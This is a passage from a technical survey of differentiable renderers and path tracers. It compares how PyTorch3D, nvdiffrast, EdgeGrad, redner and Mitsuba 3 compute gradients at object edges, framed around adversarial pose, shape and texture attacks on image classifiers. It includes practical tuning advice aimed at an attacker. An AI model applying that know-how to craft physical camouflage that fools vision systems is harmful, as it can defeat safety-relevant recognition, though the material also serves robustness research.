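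The two most important rasterizer settings are the number of faces per pixel and the blur radius. The first limits how many triangles the list can hold. Soft Rasterizer blends every triangle that reaches the pixel, but Ravi and colleagues report that a limit did not harm their shape predictions. The blur radius sets how far outside a triangle a pixel can lie and still count as partly covered. PyTorch3D defaults to one face and a radius of zero, which suit a sharp picture rather than a shape attack. PyTorch3D's *Getting Started With Renderer* uses the same values and describes them as for visualization only.

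PyTorch3D's documentation recommends matching Soft Rasterizer with a blur radius of $\ln(1/10^{-4} - 1)\,\sigma$, which is about 0.00092 at the default $\sigma$. The library describes the radius as a distance, but this formula gives a squared distance, the value of $d^2$ at which coverage outside the triangle has fallen to 0.0001. The actual distance is about 0.03, or 4 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide.

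Hard shaders, which give each pixel the colour of its nearest triangle, provide no gradient for the outline. Their blending function in PyTorch3D does not use the distance to an edge, so no rasterizer setting can add one. They still differentiate shading and texture within each triangle, so they return only the interior term. An attacker who switched from Neural Mesh Renderer to a hard shader would see much the same kind of image but lose the ramps.

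| PyTorch3D configuration | Gradient from the outline in colour | Gradient from the outline in alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Any hard shader | None | None |
| Soft shader, blur radius 0, one face per pixel | None | Only from pixels already inside the object |
| Soft shader, matching blur radius, many faces per pixel | Almost none against a distant background at the default $\gamma$ | Yes, on both sides of the edge |
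| Silhouette shader, matching blur radius | None, because the colour is constant | Yes, on both sides of the edge |

Even the full soft configuration loses the outline in the colour channels, although blurring was meant to preserve it. The coverage $D$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the blending weight, so it largely cancels. For a single triangle in front of an empty background, PyTorch3D's code at the default $\gamma$ amounts to

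$$I = \frac{D\,C + 10^{-10}\,C_b}{D + 10^{-10}}$$

For a pixel 0.01 outside the edge, where $D = 0.269$, a plain mixture, $D\,C + (1-D)\,C_b$, with $C = 0.85$ and $C_b = 0.2$ would make the colour change at a rate of about 26 as the edge moves. PyTorch3D's formula gives a rate of about $4 \times 10^{-8}$. This pixel and all the others within the blur radius show the full foreground colour, so the object looks about 4 pixels too wide on every side in the colour channels.

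*Share With Thy Neighbors* (2022), a method for reconstructing objects from single photographs, ran into this problem. Learning shape by comparing colours diverged with the standard Soft Rasterizer, so the method blends the triangles in layers instead. In a request to add this fix to PyTorch3D, the user monniert explains the cancellation and lists five earlier reports of Soft Rasterizer failing without silhouettes.

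This matters for attacks because an image classifier takes colours as input, not alpha. An attacker who passes on only the colour channels will get almost no gradient from the outline. Pasting the object over a photograph $B$ restores this gradient, because the pasted image is $\alpha I + (1 - \alpha)\,B$ and $\alpha$ still depends on coverage. This fails if the scene contains a mesh for the road or the wall behind the object, because alpha is then 1 on both sides of the outline and does not change when the object moves.

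Raising $\gamma$ also recovers the gradient, but it lets the background show through opaque surfaces. At $\gamma = 1$, a triangle near the camera could fully cover a pixel and the background would still contribute about 27% of the pixel's color.

Two other options remove gradients unrelated to blur. Per-face textures, which PyTorch3D calls a texture atlas, give derivatives with respect to the texture's colours but not the position at which the renderer reads them, so the gradient for a shape or pose attack omits the effect of a pattern sliding across a pixel. PyTorch3D also lets users detach the rasterizer's output from the gradient computation, which stops all gradients through it.

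### Nvdiffrast: smoothing only the silhouettes

Laine and colleagues built nvdiffrast to keep opaque surfaces opaque and still obtain a gradient that matches the image. It draws and shades the scene with one sample per pixel, then smooths the outlines in a separate pass:

1. Find neighbouring pixels that show different triangles.
2. Take the triangle nearer to the camera and check whether one of its silhouette edges passes between the two pixel centres.
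3. Calculate where that edge crosses the line joining the centres.
4. Blend some of one pixel's colour into the other, in proportion to how far the crossing lies from the midpoint.

Let $t$ be the position of the crossing, from 0 at A's centre to 1 at B's. At the midpoint, $t = 0.5$, neither colour changes. At $t = 0.7$ the edge has moved into B, so B's colour moves 20% of the way towards A's and becomes $0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.65 = 0.33$. The derivative of B's colour with respect to the edge's position is 0.65, which is correct, and the derivative of A's colour is zero. The backward pass then converts the movement of the crossing into movement of the two vertices at the ends of the edge, and the method has no blur width to tune.

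The blend is exact only for vertical and horizontal edges that extend beyond the pixel. For a long diagonal edge passing halfway between two pixel centres, the computed coverage is wrong by an eighth of a pixel.

Fine meshes cause a more serious error. The smoothing pass uses only the triangles recorded by the first pass, which records a triangle only if it covers a pixel's centre. If a triangle at the outline is small or narrow enough to fall between centres, nvdiffrast misses its silhouette edge and returns no outline gradient there. This can easily happen with detailed models. If an object has 100,000 triangles, roughly half are visible to the camera, so if the object fills 40,000 pixels, the average visible triangle covers less than one pixel. Triangles near the outline appear even smaller because the surface there turns away from the camera.

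Laine and colleagues expect missing gradients to slow an optimization but rarely to stop it. They tested this by recovering the corners and colours of a cube from tiny images. At 4 by 4 pixels, where the average triangle covered about half a pixel, the method still found the cube. However, the mesh tangled irreversibly in about a quarter of the runs, and the reported averages exclude those runs. At 2 by 2 pixels the method failed. The test used a new random view at every step, so an edge missed in one view could appear in the next. An attack that averages over many views has the same advantage, but an attack from one fixed camera may miss the same edges at every step.

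Rasterize-then-splat, a method from 2021, avoids the problem by spreading each pixel's colour over its neighbours instead of searching for silhouette edges. According to the tutorial *The Return of The Discontinuity Problem*, its speed is competitive with nvdiffrast's. PyTorch3D includes the method as its "splatter" shader, which produces a blurrier image.

Texture attacks don't need the outline's gradient, but they do benefit from the way nvdiffrast averages textures. When a textured object is far away, one pixel spans many texture elements. A simple renderer reads only the few nearest the pixel's centre, so the backward pass changes only those. Nvdiffrast reads from smaller, pre-averaged copies of the texture and spreads the gradient over the pixel's whole area. Laine and colleagues learned a texture from views of a sphere at distances from 1.5 to 50 units. Averaging raised the learned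 texture's accuracy from 25.6 to 32.9 decibels, which corresponds to a squared error about five times smaller. An attacker who optimizes camouflage over a wide range of distances faces the same problem.

### Rasterized Edge Gradients: a sharp image with a consistent rule

EdgeGrad, by Pidhorskyi and colleagues, leaves the sharp image unchanged, as Neural Mesh Renderer does, but derives its backward rule from an explicit model of the image. It treats every outline as a staircase of vertical and horizontal "micro-edges", each lying on the border between two pixels. Each pixel is then either fully covered or not covered at all, so smoothing would not change the image. The sharp image can therefore be treated as already smoothed, which gives it a derivative.

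If the micro-edge between A and B moves right, only B changes, and if it moves left, only A changes. The method averages the two cases:

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{dL}{dI_A} + \frac{dL}{dI_B}\right)(I_A - I_B)$$

Here $p$ is the edge's position. Ordinary differentiation supplies the interior term separately. In the example, A and B each contribute 0.325, the same as with the simple OpenDR filter. Unlike OpenDR, EdgeGrad applies this rule only at edges and differentiates the shading properly, so highlights do not stick to the surface.

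EdgeGrad's formula does not depend on where the real edge lies within a pixel. If the loss depends only on B, EdgeGrad returns a derivative of 0.325 wherever the edge lies between A and B, whereas nvdiffrast returns 0.65 when the edge is in B's half of the gap and 0 when it is in A's half. Pidhorskyi and colleagues argue that the error vanishes as the pixels shrink.

EdgeGrad also has to decide which surface moves the edge. It checks whether each pixel's centre lies inside the triangle that the other pixel shows:

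- If only one centre does, one surface overhangs the other, and the front surface gets the whole gradient.
- If both do, the surfaces cut through each other, and both get a share that depends on their angles.
- If neither does, the triangles are probably neighbours on the same surface, and the method passes back no edge gradient.

This check can fail when triangles are small. If a finely divided car stands in front of a finely divided wall, the car triangle and the wall triangle may both be too small to reach the other's pixel centre, and EdgeGrad then misclassifies the car's outline as an ordinary seam. This error doesn't occur against an empty background, because there is no second triangle. Pidhorskyi and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and found larger errors in small images, where more triangles are smaller than a pixel.

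In a comparison of several renderers' gradients with finite differences, nvdiffrast's were noisier because it missed some silhouettes. The path tracers Mitsuba 3 and redner were usually more accurate at 256 samples per pixel, but only EdgeGrad matched the reference where surfaces intersected.

A second experiment rebuilt eight synthetic objects from images. The average image quality was 20.1 decibels with only the interior term of the gradient, 27.4 with nvdiffrast and 28.8 with EdgeGrad, so having some outline gradient mattered much more than which of the two methods supplied it. The special treatment of intersecting surfaces made almost no difference to the average, which was 28.9 without it. These were reconstruction tasks with many views, so the figures do not translate directly into attack success.

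### The methods compared

All these methods work with edges directly in the camera's view, so on their own they give no gradient for a moving shadow or for an outline reflected in another surface.

| Method | Displayed image | Source of the outline's gradient | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDR | Sharp | Filters on the finished image | Moves highlights with the surface; no texture gradient |
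| Neural Mesh Renderer | Sharp | Ramp between the edge and each pixel's centre | Not the derivative of any image; can point the wrong way |
| Soft Rasterizer | Blurred and partly transparent | Derivative of the blurred image | Differs from the sharp image; colour blending can cancel coverage |
| PyTorch3D, hard shaders | Sharp | None | Omits the boundary term |
| PyTorch3D, soft shaders | Soft alpha, slightly enlarged colours | Alpha, but only from pixels inside the object if the blur radius is zero | Almost no outline gradient in colour at the default $\gamma$ |
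| Nvdiffrast | Sharp, with smoothed silhouettes | Position of the edge between two pixel centres | Misses silhouette triangles that cover no pixel centre |
| EdgeGrad | Sharp | Colour jump between neighbouring pixels | Ignores the edge's position within a pixel; can mistake small triangles for neighbours |

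## How do physically based path tracers obtain a gradient?

Automatic differentiation can compute the interior term of a path tracer's gradient. The boundary term needs a separate method, both in the camera's view and at every point where a light path meets a surface. Boundary methods take extra samples on the edges. Area methods keep the ordinary samples and change the calculation so that no edge moves past them.

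### Sampling points on the edges

Redner, released in 2018, is a boundary method. For edges directly in view, Li describes these steps:

1. Project the mesh onto the image and keep the silhouette edges. An edge is a silhouette if one of its two triangles faces the viewpoint and the other faces away.
2. Pick one of these edges at random, favouring those that look longer on the screen, and pick a random point on it.
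3. Trace one light path just to each side of that point, using the same random numbers for both.
4. Subtract one colour from the other and multiply the difference by the speed of the edge.
5. Divide by the probability of having picked that edge.

To get the speed, redner describes an edge with projected endpoints $a$ and $b$ by a function that is zero on the edge, positive on one side and negative on the other:

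$$\alpha(x,y) = (a_x - x)(b_y - y) - (b_x - x)(a_y - y)$$

After the edge's length cancels, one sample on edge $E$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{P(E)}\,\frac{\partial \alpha}{\partial p}\,(f_u - f_l)$$

where $P(E)$ is the probability of picking the edge, and $f_u$ and $f_l$ are the colours on its positive and negative sides.

In the earlier one-pixel example, a vertical edge at 0.5 separates a foreground of 0.85 from a background of 0.2. If only the top endpoint moves right, $\partial\alpha/\partial a_x = -y$, so a sample at height $y$ contributes $-y\,(0.2 - 0.85) = 0.65y$. The average over all heights is 0.325, the correct value. If the whole edge moves, every sample gives 0.65.

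Edge sampling leaves the scene unchanged, unlike finite differences, so it can use the same pair of paths to compute the derivatives for every parameter. In tests on 32 by 32 images, gradients from Li's renderer, Redner, agreed with finite differences to within 1%. Redner used 16,000 to 32,000 samples per pixel, while finite differences needed 1 to 10 million.

Hidden edges need no special handling. If another object covers the sampled point, both paths hit that object and their colours cancel. The method gives a wrong answer only when two edges line up exactly as seen from the viewpoint, a case Li never observed in practice.

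For shadows and reflections, redner uses the shaded point as the viewpoint. That point and the edge define a plane, and redner traces one ray just to each side of it. For a shadow, one ray reaches the lamp and the other hits the object blocking it. The difference in light between the two rays, corrected for how the edge projects onto the surface behind it, gives the change in light at the shaded point. The chain rule then carries that change back to the pixel. In one of Li's tests, the optimizer used 4 samples per pixel to recover the position of an object visible to the camera only by its shadow.

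### Why those edges are expensive to find

The camera has one set of silhouettes per image, but each shaded point is another viewpoint with its own set. A 256 by 256 image with 4 samples per pixel and two shaded points per path has 524,288 shaded points. A closed mesh of 100,000 triangles has 150,000 edges, so testing every edge from every viewpoint would take about 79 billion tests.

Even a complete list of silhouettes would not be enough, because most of them barely affect the pixel. The one that matters may be a short edge in front of a small lamp. Li's renderer narrows the search in several ways:

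- It stores the edges in two search trees. One holds the silhouettes seen from the camera. The other holds the remaining edges, organized by where each edge lies and which way its triangles face, so that the search can discard whole groups that contain no silhouette.
- It favours groups that are long, close to the shaded point, and in a direction from which the material reflects strongly.
- It reuses the rays that the renderer already sends towards lamps. It widens each edge into a thin strip and picks from the strips that a ray crosses.

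In the same 24 seconds, picking edges by length alone produced much noisier gradients for small lamps and glossy reflections. Li reports that even with these measures, computing the derivatives takes roughly 10 to 20 times as long as rendering the image. In their survey, Kato and colleagues name low speed and high variance as the two main drawbacks of edge sampling.

Path-space differentiable rendering, from 2020, instead starts with a path segment that grazes an edge and extends the segment in both directions until it joins the camera to a light. This avoids searching for silhouettes from each shaded point, but Kato and colleagues put its running time at a few seconds to tens of seconds per image. At 10 seconds each, the 8,000 renders in the earlier EOT example would take about 22 hours.

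### Making the samples follow the edge

Imagine the sample points drawn on a rubber sheet that stretches as the edge moves. No sample ever crosses the edge, so each sample has a useful derivative. The stretching changes how much area each sample represents, and the gradient has to include that change:

$$\frac{dI}{dp} = \iint_A \left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial p} + \nabla\cdot(fV)\right] dA$$

$V$ is the velocity of the sheet. It must match the edge's motion at every edge and fall to zero at the pixel's border. The second term in the brackets, evaluated within each visible region, then replaces the boundary term.

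In the one-pixel example, $V$ can rise steadily from 0 at the left border to 1 at the edge, then fall steadily to 0 at the right border. The foreground half then stretches at a rate of 2, and the background half shrinks at the same rate. Each foreground sample has the derivative $-0.1 + 2 \times 0.85 = 1.6$, and each background sample has $-2 \times 0.2 = -0.4$. The four samples, which averaged $-0.05$ under automatic differentiation, now average $(1.6 + 1.6 - 0.4 - 0.4)/4 = 0.60$, the correct answer.

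Loubet, Holzschuch and Jakob introduced this idea as reparameterization in 2019. Their method estimates the motion of one edge from a few rays and moves a bundle of neighbouring directions along with it. Kato and colleagues note that it does not support several discontinuities within one bundle. Suppose the pixel also contains a stationary edge, such as the line between two background surfaces, with a colour jump of 0.3. The method also moves the directions around that edge, so it treats the edge as if it were moving. The resulting error is 0.3, compared with a correct boundary term of 0.65, and taking more samples does not reduce the error.

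Warped-area sampling (Bangaru, Li and Durand, 2020) removes this approximation by giving each edge its own velocity. At any point, $V$ is a weighted average of the motion of the surfaces that nearby rays hit. The weights grow so steeply near an edge that only that edge's motion counts there. Computing the average requires extra rays around each sample. With a fixed number of extra rays, $V$ is only an estimate, so a small bias can remain.

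According to Wang and colleagues, area methods also usually increase gradient variance significantly. The one-pixel example suggests a reason. The method calculates the jump in colour by subtracting one large contribution from another, so its noise depends on how bright the surfaces are, even when they look almost alike.

### Projective sampling and the thin band

Some light paths in an ordinary render pass close to the edges that matter, so they can help locate those edges. *Projective Sampling for Differentiable Rendering of Geometry* (Zhang, Roussel and Jakob, 2023) collects path segments from the image render and moves them to the nearest boundary. The resulting positions form a map of the important edges, which guides a separate round of boundary samples. Those samples lie on the exact edge, so a poor map mainly adds variance. The method works for triangle meshes, implicit surfaces and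 thin fibres.

Wang and colleagues skip the separate round and accept the near misses as they are. Their objects are signed distance fields, functions that give the distance from any point to the surface, with negative values inside. If a ray passes within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a surface without touching it, the renderer treats the ray as an edge sample and adds

$$\frac{v\,(L_2 - L_1)}{\varepsilon}$$

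to the derivative. Here $v$ is the speed of the surface along its normal, $L_2$ is the light the ray would carry if it had hit the surface, and $L_1$ is the light it actually carries. The formula has no term for distance because two effects cancel. An edge twice as far away appears to move half as fast, but the band around it also appears half as wide.

A wider band catches more rays, which lowers variance, but it places the edge less precisely. For objects that fit in a cube one unit wide, Wang and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$. In a test that reconstructed a shape from its shadows, values of $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ all recovered the overall form. The optimization converged too slowly with the narrowest band, and the widest band left small fragments floating near the surface.

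The next table shows the scatter of the boundary term in the one-pixel example. The two area-based rows use 100 random samples, and the weak-contrast column uses colours of 0.90 and 0.85 instead of the original colours.

| Method | Strong contrast: correct value 0.65 | Weak contrast: correct value 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample on the edge | ±0 | ±0 |
| Warp across the whole pixel | ±0.105 | ±0.175 |
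| Band 0.02 wide | ±0.455 | ±0.035 |

The warp is less noisy than the band when the object stands out from its background, and noisier when the object blends in. Sampling the edge produces no noise here only because the pixel has a single edge of constant colour. In a real scene, most of its noise comes from choosing which of many edges to sample.

For complete scenes, the clearest timings come from Wang and colleagues, who reconstructed five objects on an Nvidia RTX 3090. Each step rendered five 512 by 512 views at 64 samples per pixel:

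| Method, applied to signed distance fields | Seconds per step | Average shape error |
|---|---|---|
| Warped-area sampling | 10.85 | 0.0080 |
| Reparameterization (a 2022 version) | 7.08 | 0.0073 |
| Thin band, same interpolation as the others | 4.03 | 0.0047 |
| Thin band, simpler interpolation | 2.23 | 0.0052 |

At these speeds, 1,000 steps would take about three hours with warped-area sampling and 37 to 67 minutes with the thin band. Warped-area sampling also produced occasional extreme gradients that irreparably damaged two of the shapes. These figures come from the thin band's developers and are for reconstruction. Most attacks start from meshes, which an attacker would first have to convert.

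In a separate test, the camera saw only an object's shadow, so the whole gradient came from the boundary term. The thin band's gradients were almost always closer to finite differences than those of the other methods, including projective sampling on a mesh.

| Method | Bias | Variance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge sampling | None, unless edges coincide exactly | High if the search misses important edges | 10 to 20 times the image alone |
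| Reparameterization of 2019 | Yes, when nearby edges move differently | Grows with brightness | No search for edges |
| Warped-area sampling | Little or none | Often high | Extra rays around each sample |
| Projective sampling | None from the edge's position | Lower, thanks to the map | Building the map, plus separate edge samples |
| Thin band | Small, set by $\varepsilon$ | Low, unless the band is very narrow | Little beyond the ordinary render |

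### The memory problem

Backpropagation works backward through a calculation, so it needs the intermediate results in reverse order. The simplest approach is to store them all. If each bounce produces 50 four-byte numbers, a 224 by 224 image with 64 samples per pixel and five bounces per path needs about 3.2 gigabytes. With 512 samples per pixel it needs 26 gigabytes, more than the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 3090. Mitsuba's *API reference* warns that this approach often runs out of memory on nontrivial scenes at high sample counts.

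Redner reduces memory use by tracing one path per pixel at a time and storing only the points where it bounces. Memory use then grows with path length, while the number of samples affects only the running time.

Radiative backpropagation (Nimier-David et al., 2020) stores no record of the paths. It treats $dL/dI$ as light that the camera sends into the scene. This light bounces as ordinary light does, and at each surface it reaches, the renderer adds to the gradient for that surface's material. That gradient also depends on how much ordinary light arrives at the surface, so the renderer traces a new path from every bounce to estimate it. A path with 10 bounces can require $10 + 9 + \dots + 1 = 55$ segments, and the running time grows with the square of the path length.

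Vicini, Speierer and Jakob (2021), in *Path Replay Backpropagation*, brought this down to linear time while keeping memory constant. Their method renders the image, remembers the total light each path carried, and then traces the same paths again from the same random numbers. Suppose a path meets two surfaces that reflect 0.5 and 0.8 of the light, and ends at a lamp of brightness 10. The path carries $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 10 = 4$ to the camera. The replay proceeds as follows:

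1. At the first surface, dividing 4 by 0.5 shows that light of brightness 8 arrived there. The derivative with respect to this surface's reflectance is 8.
2. At the second surface, dividing 8 by 0.8 gives 10. The derivative with respect to its reflectance is $0.5 \times 10 = 5$.

Both derivatives are correct, and the replay stored only a few running values. If a surface along the path also emits light, the method subtracts that light before dividing.

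Neither method accounts for moving edges in its basic form. Worchel and colleagues also show that derivatives travel like light only while the geometry stays still. This limit causes the errors they found in Mitsuba's interior term.

### Which Mitsuba 3 integrators handle edges

An integrator is Mitsuba's term for a rendering algorithm. *Integrators*, the manual for Misuka, which appears to be a fork of Mitsuba 3, describes the ones relevant to attackers. The official tutorial *Projective sampling integrators* confirms that `direct_projective` samples visibility changes.

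| Integrator | Light it simulates | Moving edges |
|---|---|---|
| `prb_basic` | Direct and bounced; meant for teaching | Omitted |
| `prb` | Direct and bounced | Omitted |
| `prbvolpath` | Direct and bounced, including fog and smoke | Omitted |
| `direct_projective` | Direct only | Included |
| `prb_projective` | Direct and bounced | Included |

`prb` is basic path replay backpropagation, and Mitsuba's manual states that it returns biased gradients for parameters such as vertex positions. If an attacker uses it to reshape or turn a car, the gradient leaves out how the edges of shadows and reflections move. These still look realistic in the image, so the error is not visible there. The mistake is easy to make because the introductory tutorial *Gradient-based optimization* uses `prb`. The tutorial recovers the colour of a wall, for which `prb` is suitable, but someone who adapts the code to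 move vertices also has to change the integrator.

The projective integrators divide the derivative into three parts, each with its own sample count: smooth shading, edges in the camera's view, and edges in shadows and reflections. The manual's example uses 32, 32 and 128 samples per pixel, respectively. A texture attack needs only the first part, so it can use `prb` and skip the other two.

`prb` and the two projective integrators also cannot optimize some properties of perfectly specular objects, such as how strongly a glass vase bends light.

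The gradient also depends on the version of Mitsuba. According to Mitsuba's *Release notes* (2026), version 3.7.0 of August 2025 added the interior terms that Worchel and colleagues had reported missing. Attacks that moved geometry with `prb` in an earlier version may therefore have used gradients that lacked part of the interior term as well as the boundary term. Version 3.7.0 also made the differentiable integrators about 30% faster, and version 3.9.0 of June 2026 roughly doubled the speed of preparing and compiling the calculation.

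Since that release, Mitsuba has also kept 8-bit images, such as ordinary JPEG files, in 8-bit form, and these textures have no derivatives. A texture attack that starts from a JPEG must therefore explicitly use a floating-point texture.

### Noise in the image biases the gradient of the loss

A path-traced image is noisy, and a loss responds to the noise as well as to the scene. Let $I$ be the exact colour of a pixel, $\hat I$ a noisy render with average $I$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $T$ a target colour. The average squared loss is

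$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat I - T)^2\big] = (I - T)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The gradient has a related problem. Let $\hat D$ be an unbiased estimate of $dI/dp$. The attacker multiplies it by the derivative of the loss, which gives on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[2(\hat I - T)\,\hat D\big] = 2(I - T)\frac{dI}{dp} + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat I, \hat D)$$

The covariance measures how much the errors in the image and the derivative rise and fall together. It is zero if the image and derivative are estimated from independent samples, but usually not if they are estimated from the same samples.

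Suppose $p$ is the brightness of a texture, and the light that reaches it varies from path to path with mean 1 and variance 1. With 4 samples, the pixel is $\hat I = p\bar X$ and its derivative is $\hat D = \bar X$, where $\bar X$ is the average light and has variance 0.25. If the target is 0.8 and the current brightness is 0.7, the correct gradient is $2(0.7 - 0.8) = -0.2$, so the attacker should brighten the texture. But the covariance of $\hat I$ and $\hat D$ is $0.7 \times 0.25 = 0.175$, and it adds twice its value to the expected gradient estimate, which becomes $-0.2 + 0.35 = +0.15$, so on average the attacker darkens the texture.

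The optimization then settles wherever the two terms balance:

| Samples per pixel | Final brightness (target 0.8) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.640 |
| 64 | 0.788 |
| 1,024 | 0.799 |

A darker texture has less noise, and reusing the samples rewards the optimizer for reducing it.

Independent samples remove this error completely for a squared loss. The Mitsuba 2 guide *Differentiable rendering* describes a mode that gets them by rendering twice, which takes about 1.6 times the computation. In its example, a simple box-shaped room rendered with 1 sample per pixel on a Titan RTX, an iteration took about 50 milliseconds in that mode and 27 without it. Mitsuba 3's rendering function takes separate random seeds for the image and the derivative, and derives the derivative's seed from the image's if the user does not set it. The seeds should also change between steps, because otherwise the attack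 may adapt to one particular noise pattern.

Separate seeds do not fully solve the problem for an attack on a neural network. The attacker evaluates the loss's derivative $L'$ at the noisy image, and for small noise its average is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L'(\hat I)\big] \approx L'(I) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L'''(I)\,\sigma^2$$

The third derivative $L'''$ of a squared loss is zero, so the extra term vanishes. For a network it generally is not. Take a one-pixel classifier whose confidence rises from 0 to 1 around a brightness of 0.5, following a cumulative normal curve with a width of 0.05, and add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1:

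| Exact brightness | Slope for a clean image | Average slope for noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.65 | 0.09 | 1.45 |

The noise more than halves the gradient in one place and makes it 16 times larger in the other. In a full image, noise varies between pixels, so it can change the direction of the step as well as its length.

With separate seeds, the attacker is in effect optimizing against grainy images. This may help when the clean loss is nearly flat, as at 0.65, and some grain resembles camera noise, but the result may work less well on a clean image. Reusing the samples adds another risk. If grain causes the network to make errors, the optimizer can lower the loss by making the render grainier, and that advantage disappears in a clean render.

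The bias falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of samples used to render the image. If the image and the derivative use independent seeds, noise in the derivative adds variance but no bias, so an attacker with a limited number of samples has good reason to use more of them for the image than for the derivative. Mitsuba 3 lets users set the two sample counts separately.

The Mitsuba 2 guide recommends very few samples and many small steps, but its example optimizes only a single wall colour with a squared loss. Li usually used 4 samples per pixel to recover scenes, but 256 to attack the image classifier VGG16. An attacker can check whether the result depends on rendering noise by rendering the finished object with a new seed and many more samples, then comparing the network's output with its output during optimization.

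## How much does a wrong gradient at object edges cost an attack?

An attack can succeed with an inexact gradient, because each step only has to lower the loss. Let $a$ be the interior part of the loss's gradient and $b$ the boundary part, so the true gradient is $a + b$. If the renderer omits the boundary term, the attacker moves the scene parameters by $-\eta a$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and the loss changes by about

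$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\,a\cdot(a+b) = -\eta\,\big(\|a\|^2 + a\cdot b\big)$$

The step raises the loss only if $a\cdot b < -\|a\|^2$. If a single scene parameter has an interior term of −0.05 and a boundary term of 0.65, as in the one-pixel example, then $\|a\|^2$ is 0.0025 and $a\cdot b$ is −0.0325, so the step raises the loss. If instead the −0.05 belongs to a vertex in the middle of a surface and the 0.65 to a vertex on the outline, $a\cdot b$ is zero and the loss falls, but only by $0.0025\,\eta$, compared with $0.425\,\eta$ for a step along the full gradient.

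A pose attack resembles the single-parameter case, because the same few numbers change the shading and move the edges. In a shape attack, most vertices usually lie away from the outline, so the gradient's shading and boundary terms overlap on a smaller share of the parameters. A texture attack has no boundary term because it doesn't move any edges.

### Pose

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of searching for a pose that makes Inception-v3 classify an object as a chosen wrong class. The searches changed only the position and orientation of 30 textured objects, 20 of them vehicles. The targets for each object were the 50 wrong classes that random poses had produced most often. Each method ran 50 times per target, and each run started from a pose found by random search and lasted 100 steps.

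- **Constrained random search** tried 10 random poses at each of 30 distances, picked the two most promising distances, and drew further random poses from the range between them.
- **Finite differences** used ModernGL, a Python interface to the ordinary rasterizer OpenGL. Three numbers gave the position, and a sine and a cosine gave each of the three rotation angles, so the search adjusted nine numbers.
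- **Analytic gradients** came from Neural Mesh Renderer, which replaces each colour jump at an edge with a ramp in its backward pass.

| Search | Runs that reached the target (median) | Confidence in the target (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences, ModernGL | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradients from Neural Mesh Renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The differentiable renderer did much worse than random guessing. Alcorn and colleagues attribute this to its gradients, which they found surprisingly noisy. The gradient presumably changes erratically as the pose changes, because the ramp's slope grows sharply as an edge approaches a pixel's centre. This noise is not gradient variance in the usual sense, since Neural Mesh Renderer draws no random samples.

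The ramp may also work poorly with image classifiers. Kato and colleagues multiply its slope by $dL/dI$, the loss's sensitivity to a small colour change in the current image. But the ramp represents a full colour jump that occurs only after the edge has moved, perhaps by several pixels. Alcorn and colleagues found that a horizontal shift of 2 pixels or a tilt of 8 degrees could be enough to change Inception-v3's prediction, so $dL/dI$ may be out of date before the edge reaches the pixel. When the task is to match a silhouette, a distant pixel's target colour stays the same, so the ramp remains a useful guide.

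Edge gradients can guide a pose search when the loss is well behaved. In *Analytical Derivatives for Differentiable Renderer*, Wu and Jiang (2019) estimated 3D poses from silhouettes alone, using derivatives obtained from the pixel integral. Silhouettes have no shading, so the whole gradient came from edges. They report competitive pose estimates and better accuracy than an earlier differentiable renderer.

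Finite differences include the boundary term on average, but they were probably noisy here too. The two renders in each difference were 0.001 units apart. By the paper's conversion, 0.09 units is about 2 pixels of horizontal movement, so the outline moved by about 0.02 pixels. With one sample per pixel, only about 1 in 45 pixels along a vertical outline would change colour. Finite differences still performed best, so noise alone does not make a pose search fail.

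The 60-point gap between finite differences and Neural Mesh Renderer is not a measurement of edge bias, however. Alcorn and colleagues state that the two results are not directly comparable, and their setups differed in several ways:

- **Image quality.** Neural Mesh Renderer produced poorer images from the original meshes, so Alcorn and colleagues divided the triangles further, from 9,908 per object to 147,849 on average. The images then closely matched ModernGL's, and Inception-v3 recognized 83.2% of ordinary views, so image quality probably explains little of the gap.
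- **Triangle size.** The finer meshes may have made the gradient worse. Even an object that filled a 299 by 299 image would have only about 1.2 pixels per visible triangle.
- **Lighting.** The same settings looked different in the two renderers, and Alcorn and colleagues matched them by eye.
- **Targets.** Random search in ModernGL supplied the target classes, so each one was reachable there. Some may have been harder to reach in Neural Mesh Renderer.
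- **Step size.** With Neural Mesh Renderer, the search optimized 50 rotations applied one after another. If they all turn the object about the same axis, each receives about the same gradient, and the object turns about 50 times as far per step as with a single rotation. Adding rotations raised the success rate, which suggests that some of the failures came from steps that were too short.

The loss surface was also rugged, with small regions of correct answers scattered among wrong ones. This affected both gradient methods, so it cannot explain the gap by itself, although it may have hurt the long ramps more.

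The best evidence against the gradient itself comes from a footnote by Alcorn and colleagues. They also ran finite differences inside Neural Mesh Renderer, so that both methods used the same rendered images, and again found finite differences more stable and effective than the analytic gradient. They published no figures for this preliminary test, so it suggests which method works better but not by how much.

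Even that test would not isolate the effect of wrong gradients at edges, because the renderer's gradient has other gaps. In *Soft Rasterizer*, Liu and colleagues point out that Neural Mesh Renderer sends no gradient to hidden triangles and cannot optimize a triangle's depth. Alcorn and colleagues tried to reach hidden parts by placing six cameras around the object and following whichever view had the lowest loss. Success fell from 44% to 23% for a bald eagle and from 15% to 4% for a tiger cat, possibly because the search followed only one camera at a time and could switch direction from step to step.

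The result is also weak evidence about newer rasterizers. *Transforming a Non-Differentiable Rasterizer into a Differentiable One with Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2024) gets gradients from an ordinary rasterizer using randomized finite differences. In tests unrelated to attacks, it performed about as well as nvdiffrast. Finite differences therefore have no obvious advantage over an analytic method that handles outlines well.

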